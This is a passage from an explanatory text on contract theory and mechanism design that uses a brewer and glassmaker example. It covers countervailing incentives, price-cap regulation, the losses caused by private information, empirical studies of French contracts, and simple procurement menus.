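In any workable menu, q₃ is at least q₄, so the payoff calculated with the averaged costs is never below the brewer's actual payoff, and the two are the same when q₃ = q₄. The best menu for the averaged costs has q₃ = q₄, so no workable menu can beat it. For a continuous prior, Myerson's version of ironing accumulates the virtual value along the probability scale. *No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects* (2024) uses this version to study when an allocation that doesn't separate the types is efficient.

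A buyer can also use the list method to approximate a continuous prior, but with a coarse list it overestimates her payoff. If she replaces the uniform prior on [2,6] with four equally likely costs, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5, the method gives a payoff of 12.63, although no contract can bring her more than 10.67 under the uniform prior. With 40 costs it gives 10.87. These estimates are too high because the method assumes that a glassmaker can imitate only the types on the list.

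The two-type case can also be misleading about investment. In Wang's paper, the researcher can secretly invest in equipment that makes a low cost more likely. With two types, the principal never induces an investment that costs more than the surplus it adds. With three types she may, because the profit differences between types that encourage investment are no longer in fixed proportion to the profit she has to leave the researcher. In Wang's example, she prefers to induce an investment that costs 0.297 but raises the efficient surplus by only about 0.295.

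### When cheap types have somewhere else to go

So far, a glassmaker who refuses the contract has earned nothing, whatever his cost. Now suppose that, in the case where costs of 2 and 4 are equally likely, the low-cost glassmaker has another customer.

| Cheap type's profit elsewhere | Order if the cost is 2 | Order if the cost is 4 | Cheap type's profit | Costlier type's profit | Brewer's expected payoff |
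|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 19.75 |
| 14 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 0 | 18 |
| 18 | 9 | 6 | 18 | 0 | 15.75 |
| 24 | 10 | 6 | 24 | 4 | 10 |

The first row is the menu found earlier. If the cheap type can earn 10 elsewhere, the brewer has to leave him a profit of 10 anyway, so she can raise the small order to five truckloads without tempting him to take it. If he can earn 14 elsewhere, both orders are efficient.

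At 18, the costlier type gains by imitating the cheap type, instead of the reverse. The brewer would have to pay the cheap type 34 for eight truckloads, and the costlier type could earn 2 by taking that order. To prevent this, she orders nine truckloads from the cheap type, more than the efficient quantity, and pays 36. At 24, she orders ten, although the last bottles are worth almost nothing to her, and still has to leave the costlier type a profit of 4.

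Economists call this opposing incentive a countervailing incentive. Martimort and Stole's *Participation constraints in discontinuous adverse selection models* (2022) credits Lewis and Sappington with the first study of it, in 1989. Evans's *Menus of Linear Contracts in Procurement with Type-Dependent Reservation Utility* (2010) gives the examples of drug companies that can choose between Australia's public scheme and the private prescription market, and arms makers that give up foreign sales to take on a contract. Low-cost firms would earn more outside the contract than high-cost firms would, so a high-cost firm may understate its cost to collect more compensation.

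Martimort and Stole's general solution, applied to the brewer, replaces F(θ) in the formula with F(θ) − γ(θ):

V′(q) = θ + (F(θ) − γ(θ))/f(θ)

The new term γ(θ) runs from 0 to 1 and rises only at types that earn exactly what they could earn elsewhere. In the original problem, only the costliest type earns no profit, so γ is 0 for all other types and the standard formula applies. Where γ exceeds F, the virtual cost is below the true cost, so the brewer orders more than the efficient quantity.

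Suppose a rival brewer will buy five truckloads at 5 each from any glassmaker who doesn't supply the first brewer. The first brewer's prior on the glassmaker's cost is again uniform on [2,6]. If she kept her old price list, types with costs between 2.38 and 4.62 would go to the rival, and her payoff would fall from 10.67 to 3.21. Her best reply is to match the rival's offer and adjust the rest of the list. Types with costs from 3.5 to 3.76 then deliver five truckloads for 25 and earn exactly what the rival would have given them. Types with lower costs deliver as much as before, and types with higher costs deliver 0.53 truckloads more. Her payoff is 10.59, only 0.08 less than without the rival.

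In this menu the types with nothing extra to gain are in the middle of the range. Jullien (2000), in *Participation constraints in adverse selection models*, shows that this can happen in general, and that the principal may even exclude types in the middle. Whether she pools the types that just match their outside option depends on how that option varies with cost, because their orders must equal the rate at which its value falls as cost rises. If the value falls at a constant rate, as with the rival's offer, these types all get the same order. If it falls ever more slowly, orders decline with cost and each type gets its own. If it falls ever faster, orders would have to rise with cost, so the principal has to pool. Evans reports that Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare used this distinction to explain why Lewis and Sappington had found pooling.

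Countervailing incentives can come from sources other than outside options. In *Screening with Product Mismatch* (2026), they arise because buyers differ in which version of a product suits them best, so buyers' gains can rise and fall across the range of types.

### When the regulator can't pay

Every repair so far has let the principal choose the payments, but regulators often can't. The glassmaker from earlier sells 10 − p truckloads to the public at a price of p, and his cost per truckload, θ, is uniform on [2,6]. Without regulation he would charge (10 + θ)/2, which is between 6 and 8. A regulator who can't tax or subsidise him can only restrict his price.

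Where Amador and Bagwell's conditions for a price cap hold, low-cost firms whose monopoly price is below the cap charge that price, and higher-cost firms that stay open charge the cap. The regulator sets the cap so that a firm at some threshold cost just breaks even, and firms with costs above the threshold shut down.

| Policy | Consumers' expected gain | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 4.67 | 9.33 |
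| Price cap of 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Price cap of 4.67 | 9.48 | 4.74 |
| Taxes and subsidies, no weight on profit | 10.67 | 5.33 |
| Taxes and subsidies, full weight on profit | 8 | 10.67 |

Any cap up to 6 is below every type's monopoly price, so every firm that stays open charges the cap. A regulator who cares only about consumers then has the same problem as the brewer making a single offer, and sets the same price, 4.67, which a third of the types refuse. A regulator who gives profit full weight sets the cap at 6, and every type stays open.

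Fixed costs can make exclusion worthwhile even for that regulator. If opening the furnace costs 2, the best cap is about 5.9, and firms with costs above about 5.4 shut down. Amador and Bagwell prove the general result for linear demand and a uniform prior, provided that the cap needed to keep the highest-cost firm open is above the lowest-cost firm's monopoly price. They also give conditions under which no firm should shut down, one of which is that higher costs are at least as likely as lower ones. If the regulator can't let the firm close because the service is essential, the cap has to cover the highest possible cost.

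Wei and Zou study the intermediate case where the regulator can tax but not subsidise. In Baron and Myerson's policy with no weight on profit, the glassmaker receives a subsidy if his cost is below 3.33 and pays a tax if it is higher. A ban on subsidies therefore removes the subsidy for low-cost types but keeps the tax on the others. The European Union, for example, restricts state aid and made a French ferry operator repay €220 million.

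Under fairly simple conditions, the best policy is what Wei and Zou call a progressive price cap. The regulator taxes only prices above a benchmark, and the tax rises with the price, sometimes until no firm would pay it. In one of their illustrations, customers buy 1 − p units when the price including tax is p, and the tax on each unit is half the amount by which the firm's price exceeds 0.5. A firm that raises its price from 0.5 to 0.6 then loses 0.15 units of sales instead of 0.1, which makes the increase less attractive. Low-cost firms charge their monopoly price or the benchmark, those in the middle all charge the benchmark, and high-cost firms charge more and pay the tax or shut down.

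The formula for the price consumers pay gains a third term:

P(q(θ)) = θ + (1 − α)F(θ)/f(θ) + Λ(θ)/f(θ)

Here Λ(θ) adds up how much the ban on subsidies hurts at each type cheaper than θ. It covers those types because an extra unit from a firm with cost θ raises the reward of every cheaper firm.

Sometimes the regulator should not intervene. Wei and Zou give an exact condition for this. It is more likely to hold when demand responds little to price, high costs are common, and the regulator puts nearly as much weight on profit as on consumers' gains. A tax would then do little to lower the firm's price but would still raise what consumers pay.

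## What the unknown cost takes from the principal

If the brewer could see the glassmaker's cost before making her offer, she would expect 18.67. With only the prior, the most she can expect is 10.67. The difference of 8 is her loss from not knowing his cost. Part of it goes to the glassmaker, and the rest is gain from trade that neither of them gets.

### Rent and distortion

Let S(θ) be the efficient surplus with a glassmaker of type θ, the largest possible value of V(q) − θq. A brewer who knew his cost would keep all of it. Under a menu, he delivers q(θ) and keeps a rent U(θ), so she gets V(q(θ)) − θq(θ) − U(θ). Subtracting this from S(θ) gives her loss on that type:

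U(θ) + [S(θ) − (V(q(θ)) − θq(θ))]

The first term is the agent's rent. The bracket is the distortion, the surplus the two would share at the efficient quantity minus the surplus they actually share. The principal's expected loss over the prior is therefore the expected rent plus the expected distortion. The rent can't be negative because any type can refuse the contract, and the distortion can't be negative because S(θ) is the maximum surplus.

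In the best menu, the rent is (6 − θ)². The order falls short of the efficient one by θ − 2 truckloads. The first truckload she gives up is worth almost nothing beyond its cost, and each further one is worth a little more, so the shortfall wastes (θ − 2)²/2. The averages are

expected rent = ¼ ∫₂⁶ (6 − θ)² dθ = 16/3 ≈ 5.33

expected distortion = ¼ ∫₂⁶ (θ − 2)²/2 dθ = 8/3 ≈ 2.67

| Cost per truckload | Rent | Distortion | Brewer's loss |
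|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Because the brewer doesn't know the glassmaker's cost, she pays him extra money, which he keeps, if his cost is low, and buys less from him if it is high. Only the lost trade reduces their combined gain, which averages 16 instead of 18.67. The glassmaker earns 5.33 on average, whereas he would have earned nothing if she had seen his cost.

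A regulator who cares about the firm's profit therefore loses less from not knowing its cost. If he gives that profit a weight of ½, the best policy leaves the firm an expected rent of 8 and wastes 0.67. He counts half the rent as a loss, so he loses 4.67 in total.

The proof works for any menu, so it also shows where the brewer's other offers go wrong.

| What the brewer offers | Expected rent | Expected distortion | Loss |
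|---|---|---|---|
| V(q) − 8 for any quantity | 10.67 | 0 | 10.67 |
| 4 truckloads for 24 | 8 | 2.67 | 10.67 |
| 6 truckloads for 24 | 3 | 6.67 | 9.67 |
| Best menu | 5.33 | 2.67 | 8 |

Paying 24 for six truckloads leaves the glassmaker less than the best menu does at every cost below 6, but it wastes 4 more on average, mostly because he would refuse the offer at half of his possible costs. On average, paying 24 for four truckloads wastes as much as the best menu and leaves him 2.67 more.

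### How the loss grows with the uncertainty

Suppose the average cost stays at 4, but the prior is uniform on [4 − d, 4 + d], with d at most 2. Let x be the gap between the glassmaker's cost and the lowest possible one. It is also F/f, and the rule for the best menu gives an order of 6 + d − 2x. The expected rent is the average of x times the order, and the distortion is the average of x²/2. Since x is uniform between 0 and 2d, its average is d and the average of its square is 4d²/3, so

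expected rent = d(6 + d) − 8d²/3 = 6d − 5d²/3

expected distortion = 2d²/3

loss = 6d − d²

Learning the cost is worth d²/6 to a brewer who owns the furnace and bears the cost herself, as the last column of the table shows.

| d | Range of costs | Expected rent | Expected distortion | Loss | Value to a furnace owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.9 to 4.1 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 2.58 | 0.17 | 2.75 | 0.04 |
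| 1 | 3 to 5 | 4.33 | 0.67 | 5 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 5.33 | 2.67 | 8 | 0.67 |

In the first row, the brewer knows the cost to within 2.5 per cent and still loses 0.59. She wants about six truckloads from every type, so she has to pay about 4.1 per truckload, the highest possible cost. That is 0.1 more than the average cost, or about 0.6 on six truckloads. The distortion is tiny because it depends on the square of the cut in orders, and she cuts them only slightly. While d is small, doubling it roughly doubles the rent and quadruples the distortion.

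The rent peaks at 5.4 when d is 1.8. Beyond that, the brewer orders so little from the costly types that the cheaper types gain less by imitating them. Once d passes 2, she buys nothing from the costliest types and the formula no longer holds. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 8, she loses 10.25, about half of it in distortion.

### What a signal is worth

Suppose a fuel merchant who supplies the glassmaker tells the brewer, for free, whether the cost is below or above 4. If it is below 4, her prior becomes uniform on [2,4], so she orders the same quantities as before and pays 4 less for each order. Her expected payoff is then 18.67. This equals the complete-information benchmark only by coincidence, because the benchmark is her average payoff when she knows the cost and it ranges from 2 to 6, whereas here she knows only that the cost is between 2 and 4.

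If the cost is above 4, she orders 14 − 2θ truckloads, two more than before from every type, and expects a payoff of 8.67. The two reports are equally likely, so her expected payoff with the signal is 13.67, which is 3 more than without it.

When she hears that the cost is low, she gains 4, all of it from the glassmaker. When she hears that it is high, she no longer has to keep the orders small to stop cheaper types from taking them, and she and the glassmaker each gain 2 on average. If his cost is 5, for example, his rent rises from 1 to 3. A glassmaker with high costs would therefore want the merchant to tell her, while one with low costs would pay him not to. Over both reports, the expected distortion falls by 2 and the expected rent by 1.

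If the brewer learns which of n equal bands contains the cost, the formula for the loss gives an expected loss of 6d − d², where d = 2/n. The loss is 5 with two bands, 2.75 with four and 1.44 with eight. Each halving of the bands' width reduces the loss by less than the one before, and she needs 20 bands to bring it down to 0.59.

The signal is worth much less if the merchant is right only three times out of four. If he reports a low cost, her best choice is to offer the menu for costs between 2 and 4 and let the other types refuse, which brings her 14 on average. If he reports a high cost, her beliefs are the same as when she thought most furnaces in the region were old, and her best menu brings 9.32. The average over the two reports is 11.66, so the signal is worth about 1, a third of what it would be worth if he were always right.

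The expected value of perfect information is 0.67 for the furnace owner and 8 for the brewer, who buys from the glassmaker and can offer him any menu. The furnace owner gains from knowing the cost only if it changes her order, since six truckloads cost her 6θ to make whether or not she knows θ. The brewer's price for six truckloads does depend on whether she knows θ, because if she doesn't, the glassmaker can take any option meant for a glassmaker with a higher cost. When costs lie between 3.9 and 4.1, learning the cost hardly changes the brewer's order, but it is worth about 350 times as much to her as to the furnace owner because it lowers the price she pays.

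Unlike a furnace, the glassmaker may also respond by changing the cost itself. Suppose he must spend 4 on the rebuilding that lowers his cost from 4 to 3. If the brewer can't see his cost, he rebuilds, because doing so raises his rent by 5, and her payoff from him is 15. If she always sees his cost, he earns no rent whatever it is, so he never rebuilds, and she gets 18. Seeing his cost is then worth 3 to her. She would have expected it to be worth 6 if she had assumed that his cost would be 4 in either case.

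### Estimates from real contracts

Records of contracts don't include the agent's type, so researchers infer it from what he does. They write a model of both parties' choices, which economists call a structural model, and look for the costs and values that would explain those choices. Reiss and Wolak (2007), in *Structural Econometric Modeling*, set out the logic of the method and pay particular attention to what researchers can't observe.

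Suppose a researcher has the price list of the brewing company with 400 towns, T(q) = 6q − q²/4, and a record of every order. Under this list, the company pays 6 − q/2 per truckload for a small addition to an order of q. Each supplier stops where this price equals his cost, so one who delivers four truckloads has a cost of 4. Calculating the cost of all 400 suppliers this way gives the distribution F. To calculate the loss, the researcher also needs to know what the bottles are worth to the company. If he assumes that the company chose the list to maximise its own payoff, he can use the rule V′(q) = θ + F(θ)/f(θ) to find that the last of four truckloads is worth 4 + 2 = 6.

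The company might instead belong to the state, care as much about its suppliers' profits as its own, and pay V(q) − 8 for any order. Every order would then be efficient. A researcher who assumed the company maximised only its own profit would overestimate the value of bottles to the company and find an average distortion of 1.33 when the true distortion is zero.

Wolak (1994), in *An Econometric Analysis of the Asymmetric Information, Regulator-Utility Interaction*, derived the best regulation for California's Class A water utilities twice, once for a regulator who can observe a utility's private information and once for one who knows only its distribution. He estimated both versions and found that the second described the observed costs and output better. The estimates rely on a particular form he assumed for the production function. They imply that private information caused "noticeable,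 but not overwhelming" cost increases, and that the greater harm was to consumers, who got less water.

Distortion can take forms other than a smaller quantity. In French towns where a private operator runs the water supply, letting some water leak from the network may cost him less than preventing it. *An Empirical Analysis of Water Supply Contracts* simulates the best contracts with technology and demand estimated from French utilities, and shows that a town can reduce the operator's rent by permitting more leakage.

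In *Nonparametric Identification of a Contract Model With Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, Perrigne and Vuong (2011) ask how much researchers can learn from data without assuming particular formulas. They use a model by Laffont and Tirole in which a firm knows its own efficiency and can lower its cost through effort that the regulator can't see. They prove that the data determine the demand and cost functions, the payment rule, the firm's dislike of effort and the distribution of its type. To find the cost of public funds, researchers also need an instrument, a variable that affects one part of the model without directly affecting the others. Researchers can test the model because it has implications that data could contradict.

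#### French urban transport

Gagnepain and Ivaldi (2002), in *Incentive regulatory policies*, study 59 urban transport networks in France from 1985 to 1993 without assuming that the existing contracts are optimal. Each network has one operator, who works under one of two contracts. A cost-plus contract reimburses whatever he spends, while a fixed-price contract pays him a set sum and lets him keep any savings. The operator knows how efficiently his drivers work, but the city doesn't.

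They estimate what each network should cost, given its wages, size, equipment and the effort its contract encourages. They divide the unexplained remainder into random error and inefficiency, which they assume stays constant for all nine years. To separate the two, they assume a normal distribution for the error and a beta distribution for the inefficiency. They also assume that a network's efficiency did not influence its type of contract. In support, they report that only 1.1 per cent of arrangements changed type during the period and that a test found no significant difference in inefficiency between the two groups. Inefficiency, on a scale from 0 to 1, was below 0.2 in 36 of the 59 networks and 0.904 in the worst.

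They then calculate how much welfare would change if each city replaced its contract. In one case, the regulator knows the operator's inefficiency. In the other, he knows only how inefficiency varies across networks. The difference between the two is the cost of not knowing the type. These are five of the 14 cities they report, in thousands of francs a year:

| City | Current contract | Change if the regulator knows only the distribution | Change if he knows the type | Cost of not knowing |
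|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordeaux | Cost-plus | 24,766 | 32,919 | 8,153 |
| Rennes | Cost-plus | 7,354 | 11,248 | 3,894 |
| Lille | Fixed-price | −11,454 | 2 | 11,456 |
| Nantes | Fixed-price | −6,155 | 1 | 6,156 |
| Toulouse | Fixed-price | −3,178 | 6,167 | 9,345 |

The cost of not knowing averages about 4.6 million francs over the 14 cities, while the average network in the whole sample cost 117.5 million a year to run. A franc of rent counts for less here than in the brewer's loss because the regulator values the operator's profit as much as consumers' gains. It costs society only the harm done by the tax that pays for it, an estimated 0.40 francs on average.

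A regulator who knew only the distribution could improve on the current contract in all seven cost-plus cities, but would do worse than the current contract in the seven fixed-price cities. Gagnepain and Ivaldi conclude that regulators in the fixed-price cities know more about their operators than the distribution, and that those in Caen, Grenoble and Nantes know almost everything. The evidence is indirect, because in the model a fixed-price contract does as well as full information if the operator makes no profit, and a city could achieve that by hard bargaining or by luck.

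#### French survey interviewers

D'Haultfœuille and Février (2020), in *The provision of wage incentives*, use a change in pay to infer costs. Insee, the French statistics office, pays its interviewers a small basic wage for each household on their list and a bonus for each interview they complete. In 2003 it raised the bonus from 20.2 to 22.9 euros, and the response rate among families rose from just under 80 per cent to 83. An interviewer's type reflects her efficiency and the difficulty of her area.

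Each interviewer keeps trying to reach more households until the extra effort costs her as much as the bonus. Suppose the interviewer in the middle of the ranking reached 80 per cent of her households under the old bonus and 84 per cent under the new one. Because the new bonus is 13 per cent higher, the marginal cost must be 13 per cent higher at 84 per cent than at 80. The researchers can repeat the comparison from 84 per cent upwards and from 80 per cent downwards. This gives the marginal cost at a series of response rates and limits on it in between.

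The method requires that the types of the interviewers who worked in both periods stayed the same, but not that Insee's contract was optimal. D'Haultfœuille and Février found no significant change in the housing assigned to these interviewers and no sign that greater experience explained the rise. To calculate Insee's loss, they also assume specific formulas for the costs and the distribution of types, picking those that best fit the limits, and assume that Insee chose the best bonus it could. This last assumption implies that an interview in 2003 was worth about 111 euros to Insee.

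With these assumptions, Insee would gain 103.0 euros per household if it knew each interviewer's type. If it knew only the distribution of types and chose the best payment schedule, it would gain 80.9. Private information therefore costs it 22 per cent of the benchmark. The first figure has a standard error of 21 euros, but the ratio of the two, 0.78, has a standard error of only 0.02. The brewer loses 43 per cent of her benchmark, but would lose 22 per cent if the glassmaker's cost could lie only between about 3.25 and 4.75. *Procurement without Priors* (2025) calculates a different measure, the share of the efficient surplus that a buyer can guarantee herself without any prior.

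Most of Insee's loss is rent. The response rate would be 99 per cent if Insee knew the interviewers' types and 93 per cent under the best schedule if it didn't. The missing interviews are worth about 7 euros per household before subtracting the effort they would have taken, so at least two thirds of the 22-euro loss must go to the interviewers. D'Haultfœuille and Février report that an earlier study by Ferrall and Shearer found a larger efficiency loss, 33 per cent.

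Insee could also use the interviewer's experience and type of area as a signal. Its bonuses would then range from 20.2 euros for experienced interviewers in rural areas or small towns to 25.5 euros for new ones in large cities. Its gain would rise by only 0.15 per cent, because these traits explain little of the difference between interviewers. A signal that reveals more about costs can be worth more. Kang and Silveira, in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, estimate that most of the variation in California's penalties for similar water pollution violations reflects differences in the polluters' costs of complying. If regulators could no longer adjust penalties to the polluter, enforcement would cost more and some polluters would comply less.

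Records of contracts also leave out the people who refused. The company with 400 towns would never see what a glassmaker with a cost of 7 would have delivered. *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (2026) avoids this problem with an experiment on hourly wages. Workers received a wide range of offers, including some that a real firm might lose money on, and the experiment recorded results for those who declined as well as those who accepted. The paper uses these results to see how the mix of workers who accept changes with the offer, and from that estimates the welfare loss from private information. Ordinary data cover only the contracts that firms chose to offer, and may leave out those that private information makes unprofitable.

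## How few options are enough

The brewer's best menu lets the glassmaker deliver any quantity up to eight truckloads, each at its own payment. Real contracts usually offer only a few choices, or one. Under her uniform prior, the best menu with N options earns her the fraction

1 − 1/(2N + 1)²

of what the full price list earns. With one option she gets 8/9 of it, which is the 9.48 from her best single offer, and with two she gets 24/25.

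### Cutting the price list down

The brewer's expected payoff is the average of V(q) minus the virtual cost of q truckloads. Write w = 12 − 2θ for the order that type θ delivers under the full price list. The payoff from giving that type an order of q is then

10q − q²/2 − (2θ − 2)q = wq − q²/2 = w²/2 − (w − q)²/2

The full price list gives the brewer a payoff of 10.67, the average of w²/2. If a type's order differs from w, the brewer's payoff from that type falls by half the square of the difference.

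With a short list of orders, she therefore wants each type to take the one nearest to its w. Zero is always on the list, because any type can refuse. Since θ is uniform on [2,6], w is uniform between 0 and 8. She has to place N points on a line from 0 to 8, with one more point fixed at 0, so that the average squared distance to the nearest point is as small as possible. The best arrangement spaces the orders 2h apart and leaves a gap of h after the last one. The line then contains 2N + 1 stretches of length h, so h = 8/(2N + 1). The distance from w to the nearest order is uniform between 0 and h, its square averages h²/3, and the brewer loses

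h²/6 = (32/3)/(2N + 1)²

With two options, h is 1.6 and the orders are 3.2 and 6.4 truckloads. The type with w = 1.6, whose cost is 5.2, should just break even on the small order, so the brewing company pays 5.2 × 3.2 = 16.64 for it. The type with w = 4.8, whose cost is 3.6, should be indifferent between the two orders. It earns 5.12 on the small one, so the large one must pay 3.6 × 6.4 + 5.12 = 28.16. If the company posts both offers in its 400 towns, about 160 glassmakers take each offer and 80 refuse. The company earns 15.36 on a large order and 10.24 on a small one, an average of 10.24 across all 400 towns.

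| Options | Orders in truckloads | Types who refuse | Expected payoff | Share of the full menu's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.33 | 1/3 | 9.48 | 88.9% |
| 2 | 3.2, 6.4 | 1/5 | 10.24 | 96.0% |
| 3 | 2.29, 4.57, 6.86 | 1/7 | 10.45 | 98.0% |
| 5 | 1.45, 2.91, 4.36, 5.82, 7.27 | 1/11 | 10.58 | 99.2% |

All these offers are on the full price list, T(q) = 6q − q²/4, so the brewer can make a short menu by crossing out the other entries. Money is in thousands of pounds, so a third option is worth about £209 per deal to her. If drafting and explaining it costs more than that, she should offer only two.

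Bergemann, Shen and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Information*, solve the mirror-image problem of a seller who can offer only n quantities. If buyers' values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the seller earns n(n + 1)/(3(2n + 1)²), compared with 1/12 from an unlimited menu. This is the same fraction of the unlimited-menu profit that the brewer earns. They also find that a seller with a short menu serves fewer buyers, as the brewer does in the table.

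Bergemann and colleagues borrow two rules from engineering for recording a continuous signal with only n levels. Each level should equal the average of the signals it represents, and the border between two neighboring levels should lie halfway between them. They apply these rules to the seller's virtual values. *Coarse Information Design* (2023) uses a different method to reach the same structure, in which the best menu of N options divides the virtual types into N + 1 intervals and buyers in one of them buy nothing.

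The engineering view also gives a bound that holds for any prior. Suppose we cut the range of values into n equal bands and give each band its average quantity. The variance within a band is at most a quarter of its squared width, so with values between 0 and 1 the loss of efficient surplus is at most 1/(8n²). For the brewer, w never exceeds 8 when the lowest cost is 2. By the same argument, n options lose her at most 8/n² under any regular prior with that lowest cost, or 0.5 with four options. This bound limits the amount of money she loses, not the share, so a loss of 0.5 would matter more if the full menu earned only 2.

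The loss falls more slowly when the seller knows less. *Mean-Variance Finite-Menu Pricing* (2026) compares a menu of N prices with the best fully randomised pricing when the seller knows only the mean and dispersion of buyers' values. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and the seller needs more prices when values are more dispersed.

### When the buyer can see what the job cost

So far the brewer has observed only the quantity. A government that buys a warship can often audit the yard's accounts as well. It then knows what the ship cost, but not whether a low cost is due to the yard's efficiency or to its effort to save money. Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, built the standard model of this situation.

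Suppose the brewer wants one fixed-size batch of engraved bottles. If the glassmaker makes no effort to reduce the cost, the batch costs θ, his innate cost, which he knows and she believes to be uniform on [20,28]. He can cut the cost by y through effort, which is as bad for him as losing y²/16. She can audit the realised cost, c = θ − y, but sees neither θ nor y.

If she reimburses the realised cost, he has no reason to cut it and she pays 24 on average. If she knew θ, she would have him cut the cost by 8, the point at which saving one more pound takes effort he values at one pound. He would value his total effort at 4, so the net gain would be 8 − 4 = 4 and she would pay 20 on average.

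She can't get that much when θ is hidden. If a glassmaker takes the deal meant for someone whose innate cost is slightly higher, he can reach the same realised cost with slightly less trouble. The trouble he saves per pound of difference is the marginal cost of effort, y/8. Rents therefore follow the formula for bottles, with y/8 in place of the quantity:

U(θ) = ∫_θ^28 y(s)/8 ds

The integration by parts is the same as before, and the brewer's gain over plain reimbursement, net of the rent she has to leave to cheaper types, is the average of

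y − y²/16 − (θ − 20)y/8

This is largest at y = 28 − θ. The lowest-cost type makes the efficient cut, the highest-cost type makes none, and the principal saves 1.33 on average.

She can reach this result with a menu of contracts that each share the cost in a fixed proportion. The glassmaker chooses a share s between 0 and 1, and she pays him

28s − 8s² + (1 − s)c

A glassmaker who chooses s keeps s pounds of every pound he saves, so he cuts the cost by 8s. His profit is then (28 − θ)s − 4s², which is largest at s = (28 − θ)/8, so he chooses that share and makes the cut she wants.

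| Innate cost | Contract he picks | Cost cut | Realised cost | Total payment | His profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20, whatever the cost | 8 | 12 | 20 | 4 |
| 22 | 16.5 plus a quarter of the cost | 6 | 16 | 20.5 | 2.25 |
| 24 | 12 plus half of the cost | 4 | 20 | 22 | 1 |
| 26 | 6.5 plus three quarters of the cost | 2 | 24 | 24.5 | 0.25 |
| 28 | full reimbursement | 0 | 28 | 28 | 0 |

The glassmaker with the lowest innate cost takes the fixed price because he has the least to fear from bearing the whole cost himself.

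The brewer could pay the same amounts with one curved schedule, c + (28 − c)²/32, and each contract in the menu is a straight line that touches this curve at one point. The straight lines are useful when costs also depend on luck, such as the price of fuel, because random changes that average zero don't alter the expected payment. The curve would need a correction based on their variance, as the price list did when the clerk miscounted. Laffont and Tirole (1988), summarising their earlier paper, describe the best way to share cost overruns as linear.

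### A fixed price or full reimbursement

In practice buyers rarely offer a range of cost shares. An and Zhang (2018), in *Simple menus of cost-based contracts with monotone optimal effort*, report that most procurement contracts are variants of fixed price or cost reimbursement, and give examples from Indian software, US Air Force engines and French transport. Rogerson (2003), in *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation*, shows that if the prior is uniform and the cost of effort is quadratic, a buyer who lets the supplier choose between just these two secures at least three quarters of the gain that the best menu achieves over cost reimbursement alone.

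For the engraved bottles, suppose the brewer lets the glassmaker choose between a fixed price P and full reimbursement. At a fixed price he cuts the cost by 8, at a cost to him of 4, so he accepts it if θ is at most P + 4. She then saves θ − P compared with reimbursing him. At the best price, P = 20, the half of the types with innate costs below 24 accept. Reimbursing them would have cost her 22 on average, so she saves 2 on half of the types, or 1 overall. This is three quarters of the 1.33 that the full menu saves.

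The general reason is the same as for the short price list. Let k be the largest net gain from effort, 4 in the example, and let s* be the share that the best menu gives a type. If the brewer gives that type a share s instead, she loses k(s − s*)². Under the best menu, s* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the types who make any effort, so she earns k times the average of s*², which is k/3. A fixed price gives a share of 1 and reimbursement gives a share of 0. The distance from s* to the nearer of these is uniform between 0 and ½, and its square averages 1/12. By offering only these two contracts, she therefore loses k/12 of the k/3, or a quarter.

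The pair does better when the prior is narrow, because the best menu would then give every type a share close to 1 anyway. With innate costs between 20 and 24, the pair achieves 6/7 of the gain.

Rogerson's pair corresponds to a single offer for the ordinary bottles. A brewer who ordered the efficient quantity for the lowest-cost type would offer 32 for eight truckloads. Half the types would accept, she would earn 16 from each, and her expected payoff of 8 would be three quarters of 10.67. She does better with 5.33 truckloads because a smaller order attracts more types.

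*Contracting with Private Knowledge of Production Capacity* finds that the pair still secures at least 75 per cent when the supplier also has private information about how much he can produce, and that he has no incentive to exaggerate his capacity. The guarantee does not hold for every effort technology. Laffont and Tirole's model assumes that cutting costs is equally hard for every type, and under that assumption the best menu asks for less effort from costlier types. An and Zhang let the effort the buyer wants vary with the type. They find that the pair can do very badly if that effort rises with the type and the menu induces only some types to make any. A fixed price appeals to suppliers with low innate costs, who in that case have the least to gain from effort.

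### Sharing the cost

The three-quarters figure also depends on the uniform prior. Chu and Sappington (2007), in *Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts*, replace it with a family of priors in which the probability that the innate cost lies within z of its minimum is (z/Δ)^δ, where Δ is the width of the range. The prior is uniform at δ = 1, and higher values of δ make high costs more likely than low ones. Chu and Sappington also consider a pair with a linear cost-sharing contract in place of the fixed price, so the supplier chooses between full reimbursement and a lump sum plus a set fraction of his cost.

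When δ is 4 and the range of costs is ten times the largest net gain from effort, Rogerson's pair achieves less than 20 per cent of the attainable gain, while the pair with cost sharing achieves more than 80 per cent.

In the brewer's terms, the innate cost of the batch would lie between 20 and 60 and average 52. Her best fixed price is 32, which only 2.6 per cent of types accept, because a higher price would leave too much rent to the lowest-cost types. A contract that lets the glassmaker keep only a third of his savings is less attractive to low-cost types, so she can set terms that about 20 per cent of types accept. Each of those types makes a third of the efficient cost reduction.

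These percentages correspond to small losses for the principal. Even the best menu would lower her average bill of 52 by only 0.11, and Rogerson's pair by 0.02. The savings are small because few types have costs low enough for her to induce much effort from them at a reasonable rent.

As δ and the range grow together, the share secured by Rogerson's pair falls towards zero, while the cost-sharing pair always keeps more than 2/e, or about 73 per cent. When the range is wide, its exact share is

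2 × ((δ + 1)/(δ + 2))^(δ + 1)

which equals 2 divided by (1 + 1/n)ⁿ with n = δ + 1. The denominator rises towards e as n grows but never reaches it. At δ = 1 the share is 8/9, the same as for the brewer's best single offer of ordinary bottles. Choosing one cost share and one order size are mathematically the same problem, so her best single offer also secures more than 2/e of the best menu's payoff under every prior in this family.

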